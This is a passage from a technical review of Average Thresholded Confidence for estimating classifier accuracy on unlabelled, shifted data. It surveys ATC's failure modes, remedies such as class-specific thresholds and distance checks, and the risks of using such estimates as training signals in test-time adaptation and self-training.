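ATC's estimates for new subpopulations were probably too high. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, note that current estimators tend to overestimate accuracy under real-world shifts. They reduced ATC's error on all four BREEDS tasks with a correction that can only lower its estimate. Overestimation can happen because a network that has never seen a husky may confidently call it a cat, and ATC then counts that error as correct.

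A developer who has labelled data from some shifts can try to learn a correction from it. Garg and colleagues tried this with difference of confidences (DoC). They fitted a line relating DoC's estimates to the true accuracies on shifted images of familiar subpopulations, then used the line to correct DoC's estimates for new subpopulations. In the LIVING-17 example they plot, the correction cut DoC's error from 24.41 points to 13.26, while ATC had an error of 10.22 without using any labelled target data.

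The correction only partly helped, because the relation between estimated and true accuracy differed for new subpopulations. The other estimators showed a similar gap. An estimator tuned on blurred or noisy copies of familiar images may therefore be less accurate on new kinds of examples.

### Unequal classes

ATC uses one threshold for every class, so overestimating accuracy for one class can cancel underestimating it for another. The overall estimate may therefore be right on the source data but wrong once the mix of classes changes.

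Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions on the source validation data, 800 for a common class and 200 for a rare one. It is right 90% of the time in both groups but more confident when it predicts the common class. Within each group, the scores are spread evenly and mistakes are equally likely at every score.

| | Predicted common | Predicted rare |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
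| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share above a single threshold of 0.70 | 100% | 50% |
| Share above separate thresholds of 0.82 and 0.54 | 90% | 90% |

The classifier makes 100 mistakes, and exactly 100 scores fall below the threshold of 0.70, all of them for the rare class. ATC therefore estimates the overall accuracy correctly at 90%, although its estimate for each class is wrong.

Now suppose the classifier predicts each class equally often on the target and is still right on 90% of its predictions of each class. The single threshold gives an estimate of 75%, because half of the rare-class predictions fall below it. If only 5% of the target predictions are for the rare class, the estimate is 97.5%. Class imbalance can therefore cause either too many false rejects or too many false accepts.

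The repair is to set a separate threshold $\tau_j$ for each predicted class *j*:

$$P_{\text{source}}\big(s(x) \geq \tau_j \mid f(x) = j\big) = P_{\text{source}}\big(f(x) = y \mid f(x) = j\big)$$

Each target prediction is then compared with the threshold for its own predicted class. In the example, this gives 90% for both targets.

ATC with separate thresholds can still fail under label shift, because the thresholds depend on the predicted class, and the true class is unknown. Suppose every target input belongs to the rare class. On the source, the classifier labelled 180 of the 260 rare-class inputs correctly and the other 80 as common, so its accuracy on this target is 69%. The separate thresholds still give an estimate of 90%, since there is no way to tell from the scores that every prediction of the common class is now wrong. The single threshold happens to give a closer estimate, 65%.

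Li and colleagues tested class-specific thresholds on three tasks, as part of an estimator called MOVAL. For the first two tasks, they removed training images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. The targets were 95 corrupted test sets for each dataset. The third task was to classify skin lesions into seven types, with training images from one collection and seven other collections as targets. The table gives the MAE when the score is the largest probability. The last column is for an ensemble that averages the calibrated outputs of three estimators.

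| Task | ATC | ATC, separate thresholds | Scaled ATC | Scaled ATC, separate temperatures and thresholds | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal CIFAR-10 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Unequal CIFAR-100 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions | 8.3 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Over all 197 targets and four confidence scores, separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 points to 3.50. With temperature scaling, separate parameters reduced it from 4.45 to 2.93. Skin lesions account for only seven of the targets, so these averages are weak evidence about them.

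The ensemble's average error, with each task weighted equally, was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Most of this gain comes from using separate temperatures and thresholds, since scaled ATC with these already averages about 3.2. Li and colleagues chose different ensemble members for different tasks and metrics, so the ensemble may do worse on a new task than these results suggest.

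Separate thresholds helped more, but still not enough, when the target contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, reducing ATC's error from 23.1 points to 15.7. Classifiers trained on classes of unequal size often mistake rare-class inputs for common ones and seldom do the reverse, so much of the remaining error is probably due to the weakness shown in the example above.

Separate thresholds for each class can also make the estimate worse. In Roschewitz and Glocker's experiments, separate temperatures and thresholds lowered ATC's error on 10 of 15 groups of targets and raised it on the other five. The error rose from 1.90 to 5.39 points on ImageNet-V2, which has 1,000 classes, and from 6.02 to 8.87 points on the microscope images of RxRx1, where many classes had only a few validation examples. Li and colleagues recommend tens of validation examples per class and found that about 60 gave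 stable estimates. For rarer classes, they suggest sharing one threshold among several classes that the classifier predicts about equally often.

Class imbalance is most extreme in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of a scan. In a brain scan, almost every pixel is background, so accuracy is close to 100% even if the network misses every lesion. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the F1 score instead, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true lesions. They trained a network on scans from one scanner and used 83 artificial alterations of the validation scans and real scans from 12 other scanners as targets.

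On the altered brain scans, class-specific thresholds cut ATC's error from 15.3 points to 2.3. On the real brain scans from other scanners, they cut it only from 40.5 to 28.8, and the ensemble's error was 25.5. Testing an estimator only on artificial shifts can therefore be misleading. The thresholds worked much better on real heart and prostate scans from other sites, where ATC's error fell to 3.6 points for the heart and 2.7 for the prostate.

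### Confident mistakes far from the training data

A network can be confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. If the prediction is wrong, ATC still counts it as correct, because it doesn't check whether the input is unfamiliar. Roschewitz and Glocker add a check on the distance between each target input and the training data. They measure this distance in the network's features, the numbers that its last layer turns into logits.

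Let $h(x)$ be the features of an input and $h_1, \dots, h_{25}$ those of its 25 nearest neighbours in the training set. The distance is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} \lVert h(x) - h_k \rVert$$

The cut-off is the 99th percentile of the distances for the source validation examples. A target prediction counts as correct only if its confidence is above the ATC threshold and its distance is below the cut-off. For example, if 850 of 1,000 target predictions are above the threshold but 150 of those are beyond the cut-off, the estimate falls from 85% to 70%. A variant called ATC-DistCS uses a separate cut-off for each predicted class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

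The check can only lower the estimate. Discarding a wrong prediction removes a false accept, and discarding a correct one adds a false reject, so the number of false accepts minus false rejects falls by one either way. This helps when ATC's estimate is too high but hurts when it is too low. The check discards 1% of source examples by design, so it can lower the estimate by about one percentage point even without shift.

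Roschewitz and Glocker tested the method on 13 tasks, using 18 to 259 networks per task. The table shows the MAE for some of the targets, with one confidence threshold for all classes. COT, a competing method, assigns a fixed share of the inputs to each class.

| Source and target | ATC | ATC-DistCS | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN (house numbers) | 49.52 | 15.96 | 15.17 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 45.98 | 26.21 | 12.61 |
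| ImageNet to sketches | 6.05 | 3.28 | 4.62 |
| LIVING-17, new subpopulations | 17.98 | 14.45 | 18.95 |
| NONLIVING-26, new subpopulations | 16.71 | 14.53 | 21.38 |
| ENTITY-13, new subpopulations | 8.96 | 8.15 | 12.78 |
| ENTITY-30, new subpopulations | 12.31 | 11.31 | 15.45 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) | 7.15 | 9.13 | 7.72 |

ATC's error fell by a median of 30%, with the largest reductions on targets that look very different from the source, such as house numbers and drawings. On BREEDS, it fell by only 8 to 20%, which suggests that most of the confident mistakes there lie within the cut-off. For example, a husky may be new to the network but still have features close to those of animals it has seen.

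The check made the estimate worse on iWildCam, which has 182 classes of very unequal size. Some classes were missing from the validation set, so the cut-offs did not reflect the full variety of the source. Roschewitz and Glocker also warn that the method may underestimate accuracy under extreme shifts such as PACS, where it can reject many inputs only because they look unusual. They consider this safer than an overestimate, since a low estimate prompts someone to investigate.

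The distance check takes more computation than ATC and requires access to the network's features and the training data. It was still faster than COT in the reported tests, taking 300 seconds instead of 3,500 for one large ImageNet network.

### When confidence and errors change separately

A shift can change a network's confidence without changing its errors. If confidence falls on predictions that are still correct, some drop below the threshold and become false rejects, so ATC underestimates accuracy. A shift can also make more predictions wrong while their confidence stays high. These new mistakes are false accepts, which make ATC overestimate accuracy.

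In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared nine signals for monitoring a classifier without labels, using chest X-rays. They tested whether a detectable shift is also a harmful one. They did not include ATC, so the study doesn't measure ATC's error.

The experiments used two networks that estimate the probability of each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The targets were X-rays from another collection, altered artificially in 30 ways by applying ten types of change, including blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. One monitor compared the networks' features before and after a shift, and another compared their logits. Each raised an alarm when a statistical test found a significant difference.

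The study includes a control in which the features change but the outputs cannot. The last layer computes the logits as $z = Wh + b$, where *h* contains 1,024 features. Adding a vector $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ leaves the logits the same:

$$W(h + \delta) + b = Wh + b$$

With five logits and 1,024 features, the features can move in 1,019 independent directions without affecting any logit. The strictest version of this control changed the features harmlessly, keeping all 18 of the networks' outputs fixed, and the feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests while the logit monitor raised none.

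ATC would pass this test because any score computed from the outputs stays the same. The distance check might fail it because it measures distances between features, so a large enough harmless change could move inputs past the cut-off and lower the estimate without changing any predictions.

A second control added the same amount to a condition's logit for every image. This changes the probabilities but not how the network ranks the images, so AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with the condition scores higher than one without it, did not change. The probabilities became only slightly less accurate, but the feature monitor detected five of these six changes and the logit monitor detected three.

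On the altered X-rays, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change in the features (measured by squared distance) was in directions that had no effect on the five logits. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of network and alteration.

Badea and colleagues then tested whether each signal could predict the size of the harm. They fitted the relation between signal and harm on nine types of alteration with one network, then tested it on the tenth type with the other network. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm, so values below 1 are better than that guess. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, and F1 uses fixed decision thresholds.

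| Signal | Harm to Brier score | Harm to AUC | Harm to F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean probabilities | 0.459 | 1.630 | 1.740 |
| Change in mean logits | 0.705 | 0.931 | 1.094 |
| Feature monitor's statistic | 1.112 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

The change in mean probabilities was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score but worse than guessing for the other two. The feature monitor's statistic showed the opposite pattern. Only the Brier comparison was planned as a formal test, so the other two columns are weaker evidence. They are still relevant to ATC because F1, like accuracy, depends on a classifier's decisions rather than its exact probabilities.

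Both networks had average AUCs below the minimum of 0.75 set before the experiment, at 0.733 and 0.714. Two other networks were held to a lower minimum of 0.70 but scored above 0.75, and they gave the same result on the harmless control. The alterations were all artificial, so the study cannot show how often real changes of hospital or scanner are harmless.

Badea and colleagues recommend monitoring in three layers. The first checks the images or features for changes. The second, where ATC belongs, uses the model's outputs to estimate whether its predictions are likely to get worse. The third measures actual performance once labels arrive. An alarm from the first layer alone is a reason to check the scanner settings or the source of the images, but not to withdraw the model.

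### What to check before relying on an estimate

No check on unlabelled data can prove that the balance condition holds, but several can give reason to doubt it. A developer can start with what is known about the new data. Li and colleagues designed their estimator for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. They advise users to make sure that the labelling rules are the same, that the images come from a similar population, and preferably that the classes are about as common as before.

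The next check is to compare how often the classifier predicts each class on the source and on the target. A large difference may mean that the classes have changed or that the classifier is confusing them. Li and colleagues recommend a manual review in this case, because the predictions alone don't show which has happened.

They also suggest computing the estimate with several confidence scores, such as the largest probability, negative entropy and Energy. If the estimates differ widely, the shift may be more serious than a change of equipment. Agreement is less informative because all the scores come from the same outputs. If the classifier makes new mistakes with its usual confidence, every score will produce the same wrong estimate.

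When the network's features are available, the share of target inputs beyond the distance cut-off is also useful. The cut-off is set so that about 1% of source inputs fall beyond it. If 30% of target inputs do, much of the estimate depends on predictions for unfamiliar inputs. For a safe minimum on accuracy, a disagreement-based bound is better than any version of ATC, although it may be far below the true accuracy.

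### What a small labelled sample adds

Labels for a random sample of target inputs measure the accuracy directly. With *n* labels and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Accuracy measured on 100 randomly sampled target labels has a standard error of at most five percentage points. Such a sample would probably reveal an overestimate of 18 points, the size of ATC's average error on NONLIVING-26, but could easily miss one of six or seven points.

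A developer can also use the sample to correct the ATC estimate. Estimated accuracy minus true accuracy equals the fraction of false accepts minus the fraction of false rejects, so the developer can measure this difference on the sample and subtract it from the estimate for the whole target. Suppose ATC estimates 85% accuracy on 10,000 inputs, and labeling a random 200 of them reveals 18 false accepts and 2 false rejects. The difference is 16 out of 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 77%.

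With a large unlabelled target, the standard error of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{FA} + \text{FR} - (\text{FA} - \text{FR})^2}{n}}$$

In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.0 points if the developer used the 200 labels alone. Without the correction, the developer would need almost twice as many labels to get the same precision. The correction helps this much because ATC misjudges only 10% of the predictions. In the earlier ten-example case, ATC misjudges 20% of the predictions and the accuracy is 80%, so the corrected estimate would have a larger standard error than an estimate from the labels alone.

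These calculations hold only if the sample is random. If a hospital labels only the scans the network is least confident about, it will find many false rejects and no false accepts, and the correction will raise the estimate even if it is already too high.

Li and colleagues also recommend using a labelled target sample to refit the estimator when the relation between confidence and correctness has changed. On that sample, a refitted ATC threshold only reproduces the accuracy already known from the labels, but it can be used to estimate accuracy on later data from the same target. For example, a hospital that labels 300 scans from a new scanner can use the new threshold in the following months, as long as neither the scanner nor the mix of patients changes again.

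## What changes when the estimate becomes a training signal

In every result so far, the classifier's training ended before its ATC estimate was computed, so the estimate had no influence on the classifier's mistakes. Once the estimate is used as a training signal, it can influence them. Training can also change the estimate without changing accuracy, by raising or lowering confidence while every predicted class stays the same.

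Developers could use the estimate in three ways. They could maximise it on the unlabelled target data, hoping that accuracy rises with it. They could hold it steady from one time step to the next, as the drift penalty in Temp-SCONE does. Or they could train several classifiers by other means and choose the one with the highest estimate. Choosing a classifier requires only the estimate's value, but maximising the estimate or holding it steady by gradient descent also requires its gradient.

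### From a count to a gradient

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. The plain estimate over *n* target inputs is

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{s(x_i) \geq \tau\}$$

A small change in the weights usually doesn't alter this count. If a score moves from 0.60 to 0.61 and the threshold is 0.70, the input is still below the threshold, so the slope is zero. When a score crosses the threshold, the estimate jumps by $1/n$ and has no slope at that point. Gradient descent therefore cannot use the estimate to update the weights.

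Smoothed ATC replaces the yes-or-no count with the sigmoid $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Naiknaware and colleagues make this replacement in Temp-SCONE. With a width *w* that sets how gradual the rise is, the smoothed estimate is

$$\widetilde{\text{acc}}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(x_i)-\tau}{w}\right)$$

The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so by the chain rule the slope for one example, before dividing by *n*, is

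$$k(s) = \frac{1}{w}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{w}\right)\left[1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{w}\right)\right]$$

At the threshold, $\sigma$ is one half, so the slope is $1/(4w)$. With a width of 0.05, the slope is 5 at the threshold, 2.1 at a distance of 0.1, and about 0.35 at a distance of 0.2. Training therefore acts mainly on examples near the threshold.

For the ten target inputs from the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.70, the smoothed estimate is 60.2%, close to the plain estimate of 60%. Its slope is steepest for the prediction with a score of 0.59, at 1.80, and is 1.29 for the prediction at 0.57. In the labelled version of the example, the prediction at 0.59 is wrong and the one at 0.57 is correct, but the gradient raises both scores because it doesn't depend on the labels. If training lifts both past 0.70 without changing any predicted class, the plain estimate rises to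 80% while accuracy stays at 60%.

A larger smoothing width spreads the gradient over more examples but distorts the estimate. With a width of 0.2, the smoothed estimate for the same ten inputs would be 55.4%.

### Raising the estimate without raising accuracy

The easiest way to raise confidence is to scale up the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.67. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 gives 0.87. With a fixed threshold of 0.80, ATC counts this prediction as an error before the doubling and as correct after it, although the predicted class is the same. A network can double its logits by doubling the weights and biases of its last layer, so training could push the estimate towards 100% without correcting any mistakes.

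Refitting the threshold on source data removes most of this effect when the change applies to both source and target. Suppose a source example with logits of 2.7, 1 and 0 scores 0.80, the old threshold. Doubling the logits raises its score to 0.96, so the refitted threshold is near 0.96 and the target prediction at 0.87 is below it again. With two classes, refitting cancels the effect exactly, by the Ordering Lemma. With more classes, scaling the logits, as temperature scaling does, can change the ranking of examples, so the estimate may still move a little.

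Refitting doesn't help if training raises confidence on the target alone. The gradient of the smoothed estimate makes this precise. Suppose we refit the threshold after every step so that the smoothed count on the source equals the source accuracy. A small change in the weights usually leaves that accuracy the same, so differentiating the condition gives

$$\nabla \tau = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{source}} k(s_i)\,\nabla s_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{source}} k(s_i)}$$

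The threshold moves with the average borderline source score. Substituting this into the gradient of the target estimate gives

$$\nabla \widetilde{\text{acc}}_t = \bar{k}_t\left(\langle \nabla s\rangle_{\text{target}} - \langle \nabla s\rangle_{\text{source}}\right)$$

where $\bar{k}_t$ is the mean slope on the target and the angle brackets are averages weighted by *k*. A change that raises borderline scores equally on both distributions cancels out. A change that makes the network more confident on the target than on the source raises the estimate, whether or not the predictions are right. If the target photographs are darker than the source ones, for example, the weights that respond to darkness could double the logits for target inputs only. The threshold would stay at 0.80, and the prediction at 0.87 would count as correct.

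Refitting also requires labelled source examples that are held out throughout training. If the network trained on them and learned to classify them all correctly, the threshold would be set so that none of their scores fell below it, and the estimate would be close to 100% on almost any target.

### Evidence from training on confidence

Entropy minimisation is the well-studied method most similar to maximising ATC. *Tent* (2020) adapts a trained network to unlabelled test inputs by reducing the entropy of its predictions. Negative entropy is one of ATC's two confidence scores, so Tent is equivalent to raising the mean score without a threshold.

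The threshold affects which predictions training changes. For a two-class problem, the table compares the gradients with respect to the gap between the two logits. Each column is relative to the gradient at a confidence of 0.80, which is also the ATC threshold. The width is 0.05.

| Confidence | Push from entropy minimisation | Push from smoothed ATC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 44% | 11% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
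| 0.95 | 63% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 21% | 0.5% |

Entropy minimisation keeps increasing the confidence of predictions that are already confident. Smoothed ATC with a fixed threshold has the advantage of almost stopping once their confidence is well above the threshold.

Entropy minimisation improves accuracy at first, and not only by reinforcing answers that were already right. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) adapted a network to noisy ImageNet photographs after removing the 45% that it had initially classified correctly. Accuracy on separate photographs still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when they removed none. When they removed every photograph whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

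They explain the rise and fall in accuracy by changes in the network's features. Early in adaptation, the features of test images form tighter clusters that stay close to those of the training classes, so more images fall on the right side of a class boundary. Later the clusters keep tightening but drift away from the training classes, and accuracy falls. Over runs of 50,000 steps, clustering improved in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so tighter clusters did not indicate whether accuracy would rise or fall. Distance from the training features was a better indicator, and in the later phase its change had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy. But measuring that distance requires the training data, which is unavailable in most test-time adaptation. The number of steps before accuracy peaks also varies between datasets, which makes it hard to know when to stop.

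*COME* (2024) reports the same short improvement and rapid decline under Tent, until the network reaches a trivial solution. It argues that favouring confident predictions can raise accuracy, but that the entropy of every test input should not be pushed down without limit. One common remedy is to adapt only on predictions that are already confident. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) found that low-entropy inputs contribute most to the improvement and that very high-entropy inputs can reduce it. Press and colleagues, however, kept most of the gain after removing the images on which the network was most certain, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Filtering may matter more for some shifts and lengths of adaptation than for others.

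Self-training uses the network's own predictions as labels, known as pseudo-labels. A common version trains only on predictions above a confidence threshold, with the loss

$$\mathbb{1}\{s(x) > \tau\}\,\big(-\log p_{\hat{y}}(x)\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. This contains the same yes-or-no test as ATC, but here it decides which inputs to train on, and the gradient comes from the logarithm. The push on the predicted class's logit is $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$, which vanishes only when the probability reaches 1. Li and Qin (2026), in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results*, point out that this drives confidence towards 1 even when the pseudo-label is wrong, and that confidence alone cannot then reveal the mistake. Their own method for labelling 3D medical scans trains on a confident prediction only if two parts of the network also agree on it. With 10% of the pancreas scans labelled,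 its median overlap with the true outlines was 81.08%, against 79.22% for the next best method.

Researchers have seen the same pattern with language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward normally comes from checking answers against known solutions, but it can also come from the model's own confidence or from a majority vote among its answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) argues for using confidence as the reward and notes that majority voting cannot be used to score long free-form responses.

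He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared rewards of both kinds. Performance rose and then fell under every reward, and when it collapsed depended more on the model than on the details of the method. They theorise that such rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has, which improves the model if it is mostly confident when it is right and makes it worse if not. Training was much safer on small, specialised datasets, where it avoided collapse even when all the initial preferences were wrong. They also found that the number of steps before collapse predicts how much a model will gain from training with true answers.

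Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained three models on mathematics problems, using majority votes as labels. Performance improved and then dropped sharply, and the votes became steadily less accurate before the drop. When the researchers excluded the wrong votes from training, performance stayed stable. Excluding every wrong vote requires the true answers, but their practical method needed them for only 20% of the problems and consistently did better than majority voting alone.

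These signals need no labels, and their early gains can be large. They also have a theoretical basis in the assumption that a good boundary between classes runs through regions with few examples, since raising confidence moves the boundary away from dense groups of inputs. But entropy keeps falling and confidence keeps rising after accuracy peaks, so stopping at the right time requires outside information, such as some labels or a distance from the training data. No experiment discussed here maximised ATC itself, so it is unknown how soon the same problem would appear if it were maximised.

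### Holding the estimate steady

A drift penalty avoids the direct incentive to raise confidence, but a steady estimate doesn't imply steady accuracy. Suppose that 80 of 100 predictions are above the threshold at two consecutive time steps:

| | Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above the threshold | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong, above (false accepts) | 8 | 20 |
| Correct, below (false rejects) | 8 | 4 |
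| Wrong, below | 12 | 16 |
| ATC estimate | 80% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 64% |

The estimate hasn't changed, so the penalty is zero. Accuracy has fallen by 16 points, which equals the new excess of false accepts over false rejects.

When new data is harder, a useful estimate should fall. Penalizing that fall can also train the network to stay confident, and a developer who relies on ATC as a warning would then lose that warning. If the network instead recovers from 64% to 80% accuracy and its estimate rises by the same amount, a penalty on every change would discourage the improvement.

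The penalty may still help when the data changes slowly, because a sudden swing in confidence may then be a side effect of the last update rather than a response to the data. Damping the swing could protect what the network had already learned, but this depends on the network having been reliable at the earlier step, since the penalty preserves errors as well as correct predictions.

### Three kinds of stability

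"Stability" can refer to confidence, predictions or accuracy:

- Confidence is stable if the scores, or a summary such as their mean or the share above a threshold, change little.
- Predictions are stable if most inputs in a fixed set keep their predicted class.
- Accuracy is stable if the fraction of correct predictions changes little.

Stable predictions imply stable accuracy on the same labelled inputs. If 3% of the predictions change, accuracy can change by at most three points. Stable confidence puts no such limit on changes in accuracy. In the table above, if both columns describe the same 100 inputs with the same labels, at least 16 predictions must have changed class while the ATC estimate stayed the same. Stable accuracy may only mean that a classifier is equally bad at both steps.

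The same distinctions apply when the input changes slightly and the network stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered each image in six mild ways, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. They measured label stability, which is the fraction of alterations that leave the predicted class the same, and confidence deviation, which is the average change in the largest probability. An alteration can switch the prediction from "cat" to "dog" without changing the confidence, which lowers label stability but adds nothing to confidence deviation. They also combined the two measures into a consistency score.

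On unaltered test data, consistency was worse than ordinary confidence, the largest predicted probability, at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and given a new last layer, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 87.6% of the time, and a higher consistency score 81.9% of the time. For label stability alone, the figure was 70.0%. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computation as confidence.

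Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the top two logits and $\Delta$ the change in the logits that an alteration causes. The predicted class can change only if

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The original output already contains the gap $\gamma$, so consistency adds information only if the size of the change, $\lVert \Delta \rVert$, differs between correct and wrong predictions with the same gap. It hardly differed in their experiments, where among predictions with similar gaps it separated correct from wrong 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

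Consistency was more useful when something had made the network's confidence misleading. On images with added noise, it beat the logit gap by 5 to 11 percentage points. It was also much better at detecting adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause a mistake. For the weakest attack tested, consistency separated clean images from attacked ones 83% of the time, compared with 37% for confidence, which is worse than guessing. But a detector that combined consistency with confidence gained almost nothing on noisy images unless it had been trained on labelled examples of similar noise.

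Some networks were consistent but often wrong. On retinal scans in four classes, one network was right on 62.9% of the test images but kept its predicted class under 91.3% of the alterations. Label shift was part of the cause. One class made up 8% of the training data but a quarter of the test data, and the network recognised only 12% of the test images in that class. Correcting for the class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency, averaged over the networks trained on these scans.

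The study also tested consistency as the score inside ATC. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ATC had an error of 4.9 points with the largest probability as the score and 12.4 points with consistency, so consistency is a poor replacement there. Average confidence had an error of 9.1 points.

How predictions change during adaptation seems more informative. Press and colleagues ran entropy minimisation on each dataset and counted how many of its first 1,000 images changed predicted class, giving more weight to predictions that had been confident. They used a fitted curve to convert this weighted count into an estimate of the original network's accuracy. Over 23 ImageNet-scale datasets, the average error was 5.75 points. COT had the next lowest error, about 8.2 points, and ATC's was higher. Unlike ATC, this method needs labelled examples of several corruptions to fit the curve.

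### Anchored confidence

It is possible to stabilise the predictions for individual inputs instead of a total. Joo and Klabjan (2024), in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, keep a record of each input's earlier predictions and use it to soften the current pseudo-label. The training label is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat{y}_{\text{now}} + \lambda\,\bar{y}_{\text{past}}$$

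with $\lambda = 0.3$ in all their experiments. A past prediction enters the record only if its confidence was above a running average of the network's mean confidence. They chose a relative threshold because self-training keeps raising confidence, so predictions from late in training would dominate under a fixed one. If the network switches its answer from "cat" to "dog" after many confident predictions of "cat", the record holds it back.

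The paper reports improvements of 8% under changes of domain, such as from drawings to photographs, and 16% under image corruptions. Both figures are relative, but the 8% appears to be an average reduction in error, while the 16% is an increase in accuracy. In absolute terms, average accuracy under changes of domain rose from 80.5% to 81.4% on one collection, from 61.6% to 63.9% on another and from 67.8% to 71.1% on the third.

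The gains were far larger under the most severe corruptions of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent. Early-learning regularisation is an older method that penalises departures from the average of all earlier predictions, including those made with low confidence.

| Corruption | No adaptation | Plain self-training | Early-learning regularisation | Anchored confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
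| Shot noise | 3.04 | 0.26 | 8.00 | 22.56 |
| Impulse noise | 1.76 | 1.72 | 14.12 | 26.56 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.12 | 1.04 | 16.00 | 25.85 |

Plain self-training made all three networks worse, which means that much of the benefit of anchoring comes from preventing collapse. Anchoring also gave lower calibration error than the other methods. These results are the strongest evidence here that consistency over time can help, but they support anchoring the predictions for each input and don't show that holding an overall confidence statistic steady would also help.

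The paper's theorem has a demanding condition. If an input has received *Q* relatively confident predictions with an average chance $\bar{p}$ above one half of being correct, the chance that the record favours the wrong class is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{Q}{2}\big[2\bar{p} - 1 - \log(2\bar{p})\big]\right)$$

With $\bar{p} = 0.8$ and 50 predictions, this is about 4%. The proof assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent, but successive versions of one network tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a network has confidently classified the same husky as a cat 50 times, the record of those predictions makes the error harder to correct.

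### ATC on models adapted at test time

Adaptation changes both a network's accuracy and its confidence, so it could make ATC's estimates more or less accurate. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured ATC's error before and after several kinds of adaptation. The table gives the MAE in percentage points. "Normalisation only" recomputes the averages the network uses to rescale its features, without training on confidence. Tent and ETA also minimise entropy.

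| Targets | No adaptation | Normalisation only | Tent | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 8.31 | 3.69 | 4.25 | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 5.05 | 2.89 | 6.60 | 7.15 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 3.95 | 7.37 | 5.98 | 10.21 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 14.91 | not reported | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 7.12 | not reported | 5.44 | 6.61 |

Training on confidence doesn't have to ruin a confidence-based estimate. Adaptation reduced ATC's error in 12 of 17 comparisons, counting two further methods tested on the CIFAR targets. It also made the networks much more accurate. Tent cut the classification error from 31.4% to 15.4% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 80.4% to 56.6% on corrupted ImageNet images.

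Compared with normalisation alone, adding entropy minimisation increased ATC's error on both CIFAR collections and more than doubled it on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Tent reduced the error and ETA increased it. The inflation in confidence is clearer when average confidence is used as the accuracy estimate. Its error on corrupted ImageNet images was 2.86 points with normalisation only, 12.70 with Tent and 34.38 with ETA. ATC was probably less affected because the evaluation also passed source data through the adapted networks, so its threshold could rise along with their confidence.

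Agreement-on-the-line, which fits a line to the agreement rates of many networks, was more accurate than ATC in 16 of the 17 comparisons after adaptation. Its error on corrupted ImageNet images with ETA was 3.72 points, compared with 10.21 for ATC. The method requires many networks, but a developer who is comparing many settings may already have them.

Other work confirms that adapted networks tend to be overconfident. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that the problem is worse when the incoming data keeps changing. *SoC* (2026) limits the rise in confidence while adapting a model that matches images with text. Among predictions above any given confidence threshold, its accuracy was often 5 to 10% higher than with three other adaptation methods, but only equal to the unadapted model's.

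### Choosing among trained models

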